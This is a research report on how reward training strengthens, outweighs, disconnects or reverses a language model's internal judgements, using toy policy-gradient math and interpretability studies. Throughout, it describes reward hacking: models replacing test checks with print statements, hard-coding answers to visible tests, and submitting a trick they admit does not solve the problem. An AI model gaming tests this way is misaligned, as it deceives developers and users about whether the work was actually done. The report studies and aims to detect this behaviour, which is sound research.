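# When reward training strengthens a model's own judgements and when it overrides them

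## Reward training and models that judge their own output

Reward training comes after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model attempts a task many times, and the developer scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Researchers call the score a proxy reward because it only stands in for what the developer wants. For example, a developer who wants working code will usually reward code that passes a set of tests, but a model can sometimes pass the tests without writing working code. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high proxy reward but fails to achieve the intended goal.

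In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A model got half a point for code that compiled and three more for passing every test. The models could also edit the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing this. They could get the full 3.5 points either by solving the problem or by rewriting the tests. After about 25 training steps, both models mostly rewrote the tests, replacing the checks with print statements so that the tests passed whatever the code did.

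Wu and Tang also compared the models' internal states on pairs of everyday sentences, none about code, that differed only in whether they involved an easy but illegitimate shortcut. The difference gave them a "shortcut" signal, which was higher for a test rewrite than for an attempt without one in 97% of comparisons. Signals for verbosity, formality and code style managed only 51 to 57%, close to chance. So when the models rewrote the tests, something in their internal states marked the rewrite as a cheat.

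In this report, a judgement is an internal quantity that varies with how good, correct, permitted or promising the model takes something to be. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A judgement's readout is the pathway through which it affects the model's behaviour. Researchers measure the readout's strength by altering the judgement and observing how much the behaviour changes.

The simplest claim is that reward training leaves a model's existing judgement in place but changes its readout, meaning how much the judgement influences the model's choices. Training strengthens the readout where judgement and reward agree and weakens it where they conflict. On this view, a model that learns to rewrite tests can still tell a rewrite from a solution, but its choice no longer depends on the difference. Alternatively, training might erase the judgement, or the judgement might never have influenced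 the choice.

### How a reward changes a model

The model under training is the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. In the running example, a rollout includes any edits to the tests. The grader gives each rollout a number, the reward. A reward of 3.5 points can be excellent on a hard problem and ordinary on an easy one, so most methods use the advantage, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as a measure of how good a response is relative to the average.

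Policy gradient methods then change the model's parameters, θ, by a rule of this shape:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the prompt, a is the response, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that response, and A is the advantage. The gradient term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The advantage depends only on the reward, so it is no lower when the model internally marks the response as a cheat. The model's judgements affect the update through the gradient term, which passes through every internal signal that influences the probability of the response, so training can change the readouts of those signals.

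*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the version that Wu and Tang used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one hard problem under Wu and Tang's scoring. Two attempts rewrite the tests successfully, one solves the problem, and five fail honestly with code that compiles. The first three each earn a reward of 3.5 and the five failures each earn 0.5, so the mean is 1.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.45. The two test rewrites and the real solution each get an advantage of about +1.29, and the failures each get about −0.77.

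The honest solution and each of the two rewrites carry equal weight in the update, so rewriting gets more weight in total. The difference driving this is the reward gap, which is how much more one action earns than another in a given situation. The gap between rewriting and solving is zero. On a problem the model can't solve, the relevant gap is between rewriting and failing honestly, which is three points. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, one of their two models kept solving them and never shifted to successful rewriting.

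GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a rewrite is reinforced, the reasoning before it is too, including any sentence that admits the cheat. GRPO also clips each update to keep the policy from moving too far at once, and it can add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the original model. That penalty would tend to preserve the model's original habits, including good ones, but Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now switch it off.

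Two other common methods fit the same template. *DeepSeekMath* writes all of these methods as a weight multiplied by the gradient term, averaged over a source of data. The methods differ in the weight and the source. Supervised fine-tuning uses responses that people have selected and gives each a weight of 1, so the model learns to imitate them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Lambert explains that DPO widens the gap in probability between the two without training a separate reward model, and that it gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

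In their standard forms, both methods learn from a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO learns from outputs the model has just produced. A fixed dataset directly reinforces test rewriting only if it contains rewrites, but under GRPO the model can generate them itself. In Wu and Tang's runs, the early rewrites mostly failed because the models wrote new checks that their own code could not pass. The models later produced the print-statement version through their own sampling.

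### Reading and altering internal states

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, between prompt and response. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, layers pass information through a shared running total called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. At any point in the text, the stream is a vector *h* with thousands of dimensions.

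Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. If *v* is the direction for "shortcut", the projection of *h* onto *v* roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Wu and Tang used a common method to find their directions. They averaged the activations over sentences with the concept and subtracted the average over sentences without it. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

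Researchers do two quite different things with directions. They can read them with a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from activations. Or they can intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, *h* + α*v*. Ablation takes out whatever part of *h* lies along *v* and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

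*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives a well-known example of steering, in which adding one direction to a chat model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests. A third kind of intervention, activation patching, copies part of the model's internal state from one input into its processing of another.

### What a model encodes and what its action depends on

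A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this by training models on tasks where a linguistic property was of no use. Probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from models trained on the main dataset. To test whether a model uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing the property from the representation and measuring how the model's performance changes.

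Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, named the two sides *expression* and *reliance* in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). Expression is how much of a concept is present in a model's activations or outputs. Reliance is whether the output would change if the concept changed. Their example is a model that screens résumés. It may represent an applicant's gender, which is hard to avoid when the résumé reveals it, but it should not base its decision on gender. An outside reviewer can see that a résumé mentions gender but can't see whether the score depends on it. Finding out requires replacing the gender component of one applicant's activations with another applicant's and checking whether the score changes.

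The simplest version fits in a line. Let the screener's score be *s* = *w*·*z* + *b*, where *z* is the activation, *w* a set of weights and *b* a constant, and let *v* be the gender direction. The model encodes gender if applicants' activations differ along *v*. It relies on gender only if *w*·*v* is something other than zero. The first condition concerns the activations and the second concerns the weights that read them, so training can change either one and leave the other as it was. (Fel and colleagues go on to build training penalties from both notions.)

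The same analysis applies to the test-rewriting model if *v* is the direction for "this is a cheat", *s* is the model's inclination to submit the rewrite, and *w*·*v* is the readout of that judgement. A fair résumé screener may represent gender, but its readout should be zero. A trustworthy coding model should instead have a strongly negative readout, so that the more a rewrite looks like a cheat, the less likely the model is to submit it. A coding model fails if it represents a rewrite as a cheat but doesn't rely on that judgement when deciding whether to submit it.

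*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe's weights can be a poor guide to which features a model uses. The team instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to deceive when marking factual statements true or false, and broke an existing "truth" probe down into its component features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. When the team ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%, so the probe-only features also have some effect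 on the model's answers.

Interventions can also produce both false positives and false negatives. If ablation changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn, or the researcher may have intervened on the wrong direction. For example, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models handle syntax, found that steering along the probe's direction had no effect at any strength tested, but patching in another item's internal state changed behaviour.

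If an intervention does have an effect, the cause may be that it damaged other computation. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined a failure signal in language models answering medical questions and found that 88% of it overlapped with computation that the task needed. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A probe's confidence in detecting the signal in a given case was also uncorrelated with how much steering helped in that case (a correlation of −0.002).

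To show that training has cut a readout, one would want to run the same intervention on the model before and after training, and to have evidence that the model still encodes the judgement. Wu and Tang supply part of that evidence. The shortcut direction recomputed from a trained model has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. This is good evidence that reward training left the concept's encoding intact, but it doesn't show whether the decision to rewrite ever depended on that encoding.

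### Correct, permitted, rewarded

"Judgement" has so far covered several things that a model might register about its own work. It may register that an answer is correct, that a course of action is permitted, or that it will succeed, meaning that the grader will reward it. On ordinary tasks these go together, and a probe trained to find one could easily pick up another. Access to the tests pulls them apart:

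| What the model does | Correct? | Permitted? | Rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a general solution that passes the tests | yes | yes | yes |
| Writes buggy code that the tests catch | no | yes | no |
| Solves the problem, but a faulty test rejects the answer | yes | yes | no |
| Replaces the checks with print statements over code that does not work | no | no | yes |
| Rewrites the tests with new checks that its own code fails | no | no | no |
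| Solves the problem and also hard-codes answers to the visible test inputs | yes | no | yes |

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found 150 real attempts much like the one in the last row, among 173,561 by the model Qwen3-8B. They labelled each attempt for whether it contained a shortcut and, separately, for whether the shortcut had fooled the grader. Detectors that combined the model's internal states with simple features of the finished files ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time, including shortcuts that failed to fool the grader.

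These detectors seem to respond more to whether an attempt is a shortcut than to whether it is forbidden. Jiang and colleagues used prompts that permitted shortcuts, including one that told the model to get the tests to pass by any means necessary, because only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt took one. The instructions therefore allowed the shortcuts, even though a designer would not want them. The detectors worked about as well on attempts made without that permission. It is also unclear whether Wu and Tang's direction tracks what is forbidden, because its definition mixes what is easy with what is illegitimate.

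During a single training run, a model can come to judge an answer incorrect while still expecting it to succeed. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model against tests that it could pass with an object that counts as equal to anything. At step 40 the model submitted this trick and treated it as a valid answer in its reasoning. At step 140 it submitted the same trick but wrote "This is not solving the problem", adding that the tests would accept it anyway. Written reasoning is weaker evidence of the model's judgement than a measurement of its internal states.

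The simple claim predicts different effects for different kinds of judgement. An accurate judgement that something will be rewarded agrees with the reward by definition, so training should strengthen its readout on every problem. Judgements of correctness and permission agree with the reward on problems the model can solve honestly, but conflict with it where a rewrite is rewarded and an honest attempt is not. A single run could therefore make a model more responsive to its judgement of what will be rewarded and less responsive to its judgements of correctness and permission.

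## Why the correlation between judgement and reward decides the outcome

A policy with two parameters is enough to derive the simple claim and find where it fails. A language model has billions of parameters, so this policy is only an illustration. It shows what follows from the claim's premises, but not whether they hold in a real model.

### A policy with one judgement

On each problem the policy either takes a shortcut, such as rewriting the tests, or makes an honest attempt. Let *e* be its judgement of the shortcut, positive if the shortcut seems acceptable and negative if it seems like a cheat. The probability of taking the shortcut is

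π = σ(b + w·e)

The logistic function σ turns any number, called the logit, into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27. Here *w* is the readout, and *b* is the tendency to take shortcuts whatever the judgement. With *w* = 1 and *b* = 0, the policy takes 73% of the shortcuts it judges acceptable (*e* = 1) and 27% of those it judges unacceptable (*e* = −1).

Let Δ be the reward gap, here the shortcut's reward minus the honest attempt's. The average reward on a problem is then the honest reward plus πΔ, so a shortcut has an advantage of (1−π)Δ and an honest attempt has one of −πΔ. The gradient terms for *w* are (1−π)e and −πe. Multiplying each advantage by its gradient term, weighting by how often each action occurs and adding the two gives π(1−π)Δe. Averaged over problems, the policy gradient is

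change in w ∝ E[π(1−π)·Δ·e]

change in b ∝ E[π(1−π)·Δ]

The factor π(1−π) peaks at 0.25 when the policy takes the shortcut half the time and shrinks towards zero when it almost always or almost never does, so a model learns little from an action it rarely samples. The factor is never negative, so the direction of the change depends on the sign of Δ·e.

Suppose that the policy approves of the shortcut on half of the problems and disapproves on the other half, with *w* = 1 and *b* = 0. Then π(1−π) is 0.197 on every problem, and the gradients depend only on which shortcuts pay:

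| Which shortcuts pay | Reward gap Δ | Gradient on *w* | Gradient on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those judged acceptable pay, the others cost reward | e | +0.197 | 0 |
| Those judged unacceptable pay, the others cost reward | −e | −0.197 | 0 |
| All of them pay | 1 | 0 | +0.197 |

Training strengthens the readout when judgement and reward agree, and weakens it by the same amount when they conflict. When every shortcut is rewarded, the readout does not change, but the general tendency, *b*, grows. The judgement still makes cheating less likely than it would otherwise be, but *b* becomes too large for that to change the result.

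The last case is that simple only at the start. As *b* grows, the policy takes nearly all the shortcuts it approves of, so most of the remaining reward lies in those it disapproves of, and the gradient on *w* turns negative. If training continues without restraint, *w* falls to 0.85 by the time the policy takes half of the shortcuts it disapproves of, 0.18 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%, approaching zero but never crossing it.

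Training changes the readout according to the average product of judgement and reward gap, with the judgement measured from zero rather than from its average, so the readout can change even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the policy marks the shortcut as a cheat on every problem (*e* = −1) and the shortcut always earns the reward. The judgement never varies, so it can't correlate with reward, yet the gradient on *w* is −0.197, because lowering *w* raises the logit as much as raising *b* does. If *w* and *b* learn at the same speed, *b* is 2 and *w* is −1 by the time the policy takes 95% of shortcuts. Test rewriting may be closer to this case than to the balanced ones, since a rewrite looks like a cheat on nearly every problem.

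GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. With two possible actions and a large group, that standard deviation is |Δ|·√(π(1−π)), so the size of the gap cancels and only its sign remains. A shortcut that earns a tenth of a point more than an honest attempt then has as much effect on the readout as one that earns three points more.

### Where the idea comes from

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argued that reward is best understood as something that chisels "cognitive grooves" into a network, not as a goal the network adopts. Rewarding a network for putting away rubbish strengthens its routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish, even if the network doesn't represent reward at all. The essay also suggested in a footnote that updates come more easily along existing abstractions. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves can learn from one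 fright with a bear to run from large furry animals in general.

Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before the rewarded action. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this claim as untrue in general for policy gradient methods, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The original claim fails in the conflict case, where the judgement "this is a cheat" is active just before every rewarded shortcut, but training weakens its readout because the judgement was making the shortcut less likely.

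*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* restates the idea in terms of a cognitive pattern's influence, the degree to which the pattern is counterfactually responsible for what the model does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being selected. Influence in this sense is close to the readout as defined here. *Physics of RL* puts the same idea into equations, with a sigmoid much like the one above. The share of rollouts that show some pattern, such as explicit reasoning about reward, grows when those rollouts get more reward than the rest. The author warns against taking the model's details too seriously, and proposes building small language models in which researchers could measure or even set these quantities.

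### Four outcomes, and how to tell them apart

A researcher can tell the possible outcomes apart by intervening on the judgement. Suppose the trained model is about to submit something it marks as a cheat, and the researcher changes its internal state so that *e* goes from −1 to +1. The logit then changes by 2*w*.

| Outcome | What training has done | Effect of making the cheat look acceptable |
|---|---|---|
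| Recruitment | *w* is larger than before | The shortcut becomes much more likely, more so than before training |
| Outweighing | *w* is still positive, but *b* is large | The logit rises, but the choice is nearly always the same |
| Disconnection | *w* is close to zero | None |
| Reversal | *w* is negative | The shortcut becomes less likely |

Outweighing and disconnection are easy to confuse. With *b* = 5 and *w* = 1, the policy takes 98.2% of the shortcuts it disapproves of and 99.8% of those it approves of. Counting test rewrites would show almost no effect from the intervention, even though it shifts the logit by exactly as much as it did before training. Telling the two apart requires measuring probabilities precisely or testing problems where the probability of taking the shortcut is still far from 0 and 1.

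A developer could restore the effect of an outweighed judgement by lowering the general tendency, *b*, perhaps with an instruction or a little further training. If the judgement is disconnected, however, lowering *b* would reduce good and bad shortcuts alike.

### Why the judgement can outlast its readout

Nothing so far explains why training would leave the judgement itself alone. To see that, split the judgement into two parts and write *e* = *u*·*s*. Here *s* is the raw evidence in the problem and the attempt, and *u* is how strongly the network encodes it. The logit becomes b + w·u·s, and training can change both *u* and *w*. With G standing for E[π(1−π)·Δ·s],

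change in w ∝ G·u

change in u ∝ G·w

Each number changes at a rate proportional to the other. With a strong encoding (*u* = 2) and a weak readout (*w* = 0.5), the readout changes four times as fast as the encoding. If the policy doesn't use a judgement at all (*w* = 0), the judgement's encoding gets no gradient.

These equations also imply a conservation law. In the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, *u*² and *w*² both change at the rate 2*Guw*, so *u*² − *w*² stays constant. If *u* starts at 2 and *w* at 0.5, the difference is 3.75. Under conflict, the readout *w* can fall to zero, at which point the encoding *u* is √3.75, or about 1.94, which is 3% below its starting value.

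If *u* and *w* both start at 1, the difference is zero, so the two must stay equal. Under conflict they decay together, and the judgement fades along with its influence. If the readout starts out stronger than the encoding, the encoding reaches zero first, and training changes the judgement itself. The simple claim therefore holds only if the encoding starts out stronger than the readout, a condition left unstated.

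Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved the general form of this law in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, for networks whose units are linear or use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. For every hidden unit, gradient flow preserves the difference between the sum of its squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If the network starts with very small weights, the two sums therefore stay nearly equal.

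From a balanced start, the judgement decays if only the decision to take a shortcut uses it, but other uses can preserve it because the law counts all of a unit's outgoing weights. An encoding of *u* = 2 is exactly balanced by sixteen outgoing weights of 0.5, since sixteen times 0.25 is 4. If conflict removes one of them and the other fifteen stay as they are, *u* falls to 1.94, just as before. If training removes all sixteen together, the encoding decays too. The same judgement might also help a model predict what a code reviewer would write, find bugs or answer a direct question about whether an attempt is honest. On this account, judgements with many uses should survive reward training better than judgements that serve a single decision.

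*Get rich quick* (2024) reaches a related conclusion from exact solutions of small networks. The imbalance between layers at the start of training determines how much a network changes its features rather than just how it uses them. The features change more when the starting point makes the earlier layers learn faster.

### A concept that gets no gradient can still come back

Fel and colleagues prove a similar result (Proposition 1) for a concept that researchers have deliberately blocked. In their network, an encoder turns the input into activations, a fixed projection removes the direction that carries the unwanted concept, and a final layer reads the rest. The projection also blocks the gradient on its way back, so the components of the encoder and final layer along the removed direction get no gradient, and the old encoding stays frozen.

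The network nevertheless recovers the concept, because the encoder starts representing it along the direction that the final layer already uses for legitimate features. The speed of recovery depends on how strongly the final layer responds to that direction and on how much the concept would reduce the remaining errors. It doesn't depend on how much of the concept has already been recovered, so recovery starts with the first training step. In one simulation, the correlation between the concept and one coordinate of the information available to the final layer rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

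The frozen encoding matches the toy policy, in which an unread judgement gets no gradient. But nothing there holds the readout *w* at zero. The gradient on *w* is G·*u*, and *u* is still large because the judgement survived. So if a later stage of training rewards honest work, the model can quickly start using the judgement again, and if the conflict continues, it can just as quickly start using it backwards.

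### How far the readout falls

The penalty for drifting from the original model is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, multiplied by a strength β. With such a penalty, training has a definite endpoint. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With only two actions, this means that

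final logit = initial logit + Δ/β

Suppose the reward conflicts with the judgement in proportion to it, so that Δ = −c·e. The final logit is then b₀ + (w₀ − c/β)·e, and the readout ends at w₀ − c/β. With w₀ = 1 and β = 0.5:

| Strength of the conflict, *c* | Final readout | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | The policy still reads the judgement, but more weakly |
| 0.5 | 0 | The policy does not read it |
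| 1 | −1 | The policy reads it in reverse |

The readout ends at exactly zero only if *c* equals w₀β. A slightly weaker conflict leaves some of the readout in place, and a slightly stronger one reverses it. So under lasting conflict, disconnection is the boundary between a weakened judgement and a reversed one. This is the main correction to the simple claim, which treats disconnection as the natural result of conflict. (Evidence of actual reversal in language models comes later.)

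The KL penalty also matters when every shortcut is rewarded. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, training adds 2 to the initial logit and leaves *w* at exactly 1, so this remains a case of outweighing. The policy takes 73% of the shortcuts it disapproves of and 95% of those it approves of. Without a penalty, *w* slides towards zero, so training gradually turns outweighing into disconnection. This difference matters for the many reasoning models trained without a KL penalty.

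*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the penalty's weight β is small, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs the penalty, however far the policy has to move from the original model. Such training can also narrow the policy to a few rewarded outputs. With no penalty at all, the readout in the conflict case keeps falling without reaching an endpoint.

The formula describes methods that use the raw reward gap, so it doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, where the size of the gap cancels out. It also determines only what the final policy does. A model could reach the same behaviour by changing the readout, changing the encoding or relying on another feature that correlates with the judgement.

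### What could leave a judgement unread

In the conflict case without a penalty, training changes the readout *w* fastest at zero, because the policy is most undecided there. The gradient on *w* is −0.25 when *w* is 0, compared with −0.197 when *w* is 1. The readout takes as long to fall from 1 to 0 as from 0 to −1. If experiments find disconnection in trained models, something must have held the readout near zero, and there are at least three candidates.

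If a developer stops training once the reward levels off, the model may still be partway through a change in what it relies on. Fel and colleagues analyse such a case in their linear network, after the projection has removed the unwanted concept. If the concept correlates with legitimate features, the network first recovers performance by using both the concept and those features, and only later moves the rest of the weight back to the concept. With a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the right moment leaves the network's reliance on the concept at 53% of its original level, with about 2% of the lost performance not yet recovered. With no correlation, stopping early has no benefit.

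The policy may also have saturated, meaning that it takes the shortcut so consistently that π(1−π) is close to zero. This happens when every shortcut is rewarded. The readout drifts towards zero and stays there, because by then there is almost no reward left to gain. Getting the policy to take 99% of the shortcuts it disapproves of needs about 26 times as much training as getting it to take half of them. So reward that does not depend on a judgement may disconnect it more reliably than reward that opposes it.

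The third candidate is another feature that already predicts the reward. Suppose the model also has an accurate expectation *f* of what the grader will accept, read with strength *v*. In the conflict case *f* is the opposite of *e*, and the logit is w·e + v·f. With *w* = 1 and *v* = 5, the gradient on *w* is −0.018, about an eleventh of what it was without the second feature. The policy already gets nearly all the available reward by using *f*, so training changes the readout of the judgement very little, whatever its value was. A strong readout stays strong but is outweighed, and one near zero stays near zero.

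*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed that a frequent feature can slow the learning of a rarer one, even when the rarer one is just as informative. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates. When a small shift made the horizontal coordinate sufficient on its own, the network used only that one. Both papers concern features that a network has yet to learn, so applying the idea to an existing readout is an extension, though the arithmetic is the same.

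### Where the argument could fail

The derivation assumes that the judgement exists before reward training begins, that its readout follows the product of the judgement and the reward gap, that a judgement gets little gradient if it is not read out, and that nothing else weakens the judgement.

The first premise matters because it affects how fast training changes a judgement's influence. The judgement's total effect on the logit is *u*·*w*, which changes at a rate proportional to *u*² + *w*². That sum is 4.25 for the established judgement, with *u* = 2 and *w* = 0.5, and 0.02 for a faint one with both at 0.1. Training therefore changes the established judgement's influence more than 200 times as fast, and gradient starvation can then keep the faint one from catching up. This supports Turner's suggestion about existing abstractions and means a short run is more likely to recruit an existing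 judgement than to build a new one. The argument doesn't apply if the model has no usable judgement to begin with.

The second premise fails when features overlap. Suppose the directions for "acceptable" and "short solution" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the reward favours short solutions. When training raises the final layer's reading of "short solution" by one unit, the reading of "acceptable" rises by half a unit, even if acceptability is unrelated to the reward. Training can also create this kind of overlap. Fel and colleagues found that a rebuilt concept shared its direction with legitimate features, so removing the concept again also removed part of those features. A measured change in a readout is therefore weak evidence that the judgement correlates with reward, unless the experiment also checks the neighbouring features.

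Several parts of a model can read the same judgement, which complicates the third premise. If a decision doesn't read the judgement, the judgement gets no gradient through that decision, but it still gets gradient through everything else that reads it. This usually helps preserve the judgement, but it can also reshape it if the other uses need a somewhat different signal. Any claim that the model doesn't read the judgement also has to specify which output is meant. Training could cut the path from "this is a cheat" to the decision to submit and leave the path to the model's written reasoning intact. That would fit Beigi and colleagues' model, which wrote that its trick didn't solve the problem and submitted it anyway.

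The fourth premise is the weakest, because real training departs from gradient flow in several ways, including taking finite steps and using random batches of data. In *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré found that conservation laws still hold approximately in this setting, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. *Get rich quick* lists both departures as limitations of its theory.

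Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, does more damage. By Marcotte and colleagues' result, it also shrinks the difference *u*² − *w*², which is otherwise conserved. If weight decay alone would have halved every weight over a run, this difference falls from 3.75 to 0.94. When the readout reaches zero, *u* is then 0.97, about half its starting value.

Most language model training uses Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version in which every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. With one weight per layer, this version conserves |*u*| − |*w*| instead of the difference of squares. If *u* starts at 2 and *w* at 0.5, the encoding *u* falls to 1.5 by the time the readout *w* reaches zero, a loss of 25% instead of 3%. They found no conservation law in the larger linear networks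 they tested. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) explains that the balance between layers holds if the optimiser scales every weight by the same factor, and that otherwise it can drift, at a rate limited by how unequal the factors are.

The network's structure also matters. In a transformer, one block of layers may compute a judgement that a later block uses. For convolutional networks with residual connections, Marcotte and colleagues proved that no conservation law links consecutive linear layers in different blocks. If the same is true of transformers, the law protects a judgement within a block but not as it passes from one block to the next.

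None of this implies that training erases judgements. The gradient on a judgement's encoding is still proportional to the readout, whatever the optimiser does with that gradient, and other uses of the judgement still support the encoding. But the exact figures of 1.94 and 3% hold only for gradient flow, and we would have to measure whether judgements survive in a language model. Wu and Tang's cosine similarity of 0.99 shows that the shortcut direction hardly turned during training, but not whether the signal along it got weaker.

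The toy policy has a single readout for all problems, but a language model is nonlinear and can read a judgement differently in different situations. Suppose the reward agrees with the judgement on problems the model can solve and conflicts with it on problems it can't. A model that can distinguish the two could strengthen the readout on the solvable problems and reverse it on the others. If an experimenter steered the judgement on a mixture of both, the effects would cancel, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped reading the judgement. To avoid this error, experimenters have to report the effect of an intervention separately for problems with different reward gaps.

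## When reward agrees with the model's judgement

In the toy policy, reward that agrees with a judgement strengthens the readout of that judgement. In a language model, training could also make the judgement itself better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or apply an existing judgement to a new task. Several recent studies conclude that reward training builds on signals the model already had, but they did not all measure the same change.

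### A maze with no associations

Models already have associations with most training tasks. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, has read a lot about why insecure code is bad, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of that reading. In *How's it going?* (May 2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov tried to remove these associations by training several language models to move through mazes made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning: a set square, a card index and a receipt. On each turn the model chose one of four directions. It gained 20 points for reaching one emoji, lost 10 for reaching another, and lost 0.1 for each step on the neutral one.

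The team averaged the trained model's activations over moves that led to each emoji and subtracted the average for the other two. This gave a reward vector and a punishment vector, which pointed in nearly opposite directions. Both had effects in contexts unrelated to the maze. The punishment vector promoted words for failure and impossibility, and it pointed in a similar direction to the model's vectors for negative emotions. Adding it to the activations made models describe themselves more negatively, express less confidence, refuse harmless requests and backtrack excessively. The reward vector did the opposite. It was also more active on correct answers to maths and general-knowledge questions than on incorrect ones, even among answers the model gave with similar confidence.

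Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis, an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals. They don't claim that the model experiences anything. This report counts the axis as a judgement. As a control, they swapped the rewarded and penalised emoji and found the same effects, so the effects depend on the reward and not the emoji. They also varied the model's size and family and the training algorithm.

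Most importantly, the vectors also work in a copy of the model that was never trained on the maze. Adding them changes the copy's sentiment, confidence, refusals and backtracking in the same way. They also track whether the copy's answers are correct, but not whether it succeeds in the maze. So the judgement and many of its effects existed before maze training, which taught the model to apply the judgement to the emoji.

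A possible explanation comes from the equations for the encoding *u* and the readout *w*, in which each changes in proportion to the other. Before training, *u* is close to zero for this task because the axis hardly encodes which moves lead to reward. If the axis already influences what the model does, *w* is not close to zero. Training then mostly changes *u*, and the model learns to represent rewarded moves along a direction that already affects its behaviour. This explanation assumes that the axis affects the choice of moves. The steering experiments measured behaviour outside the maze, so they don't show whether it does. This could be tested directly by removing the axis from a maze-trained model and checking whether the model still finds the reward.

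Reward is not essential to the result, since the effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on selected examples. The toy policy behaves similarly. If *y* is 1 when an example contains the action and 0 otherwise, imitation changes the readout in proportion to E[(y−π)·e]. The readout grows if, where the judgement is favourable, the action is more frequent in the examples than under the policy. Both policy gradients and well-chosen examples can produce this agreement between action and judgement.

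A replication on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, davidafrica's *functional-wellbeing*, suggests that the axis comes to represent the maze only once the model has learned it. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was +0.15 after 100 training steps and −0.86 after 375, close to the original study's −0.85. In a run of Llama-3.1-8B that never mastered the maze, it was +0.09. Qwen3-4B reached −0.54, but this is weak evidence, because subtracting the average of the other two sets of activations from each set would already give −0.5 if all three were equally far apart. The original finding held up in a stricter check, in which Han and colleagues measured both vectors from the neutral emoji alone. Equal spacing would then give +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

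Sharing one axis between tasks also has a drawback. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* points out that the axis both registers failure and drives the model's reactions to it. Training that moves the activations of failing attempts towards those of successful ones might make a model calmer, but it could also make the model less able to tell that it is failing.

### What a fixed dictionary shows

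Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through a whole GRPO run on maths problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a single autoencoder on activations pooled from 13 stages of the run and then kept it fixed, because separate autoencoders for each stage would produce lists of features that don't match up.

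The changes were small and gradual, and most of them occurred in about ten features near the model's output. When the team added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model, it recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, by their overall estimate. This is strong evidence that training draws on what is already in the model, but most of the features respond to arithmetic operators, the markers around formulas and the breaks between steps, and are not judgements.

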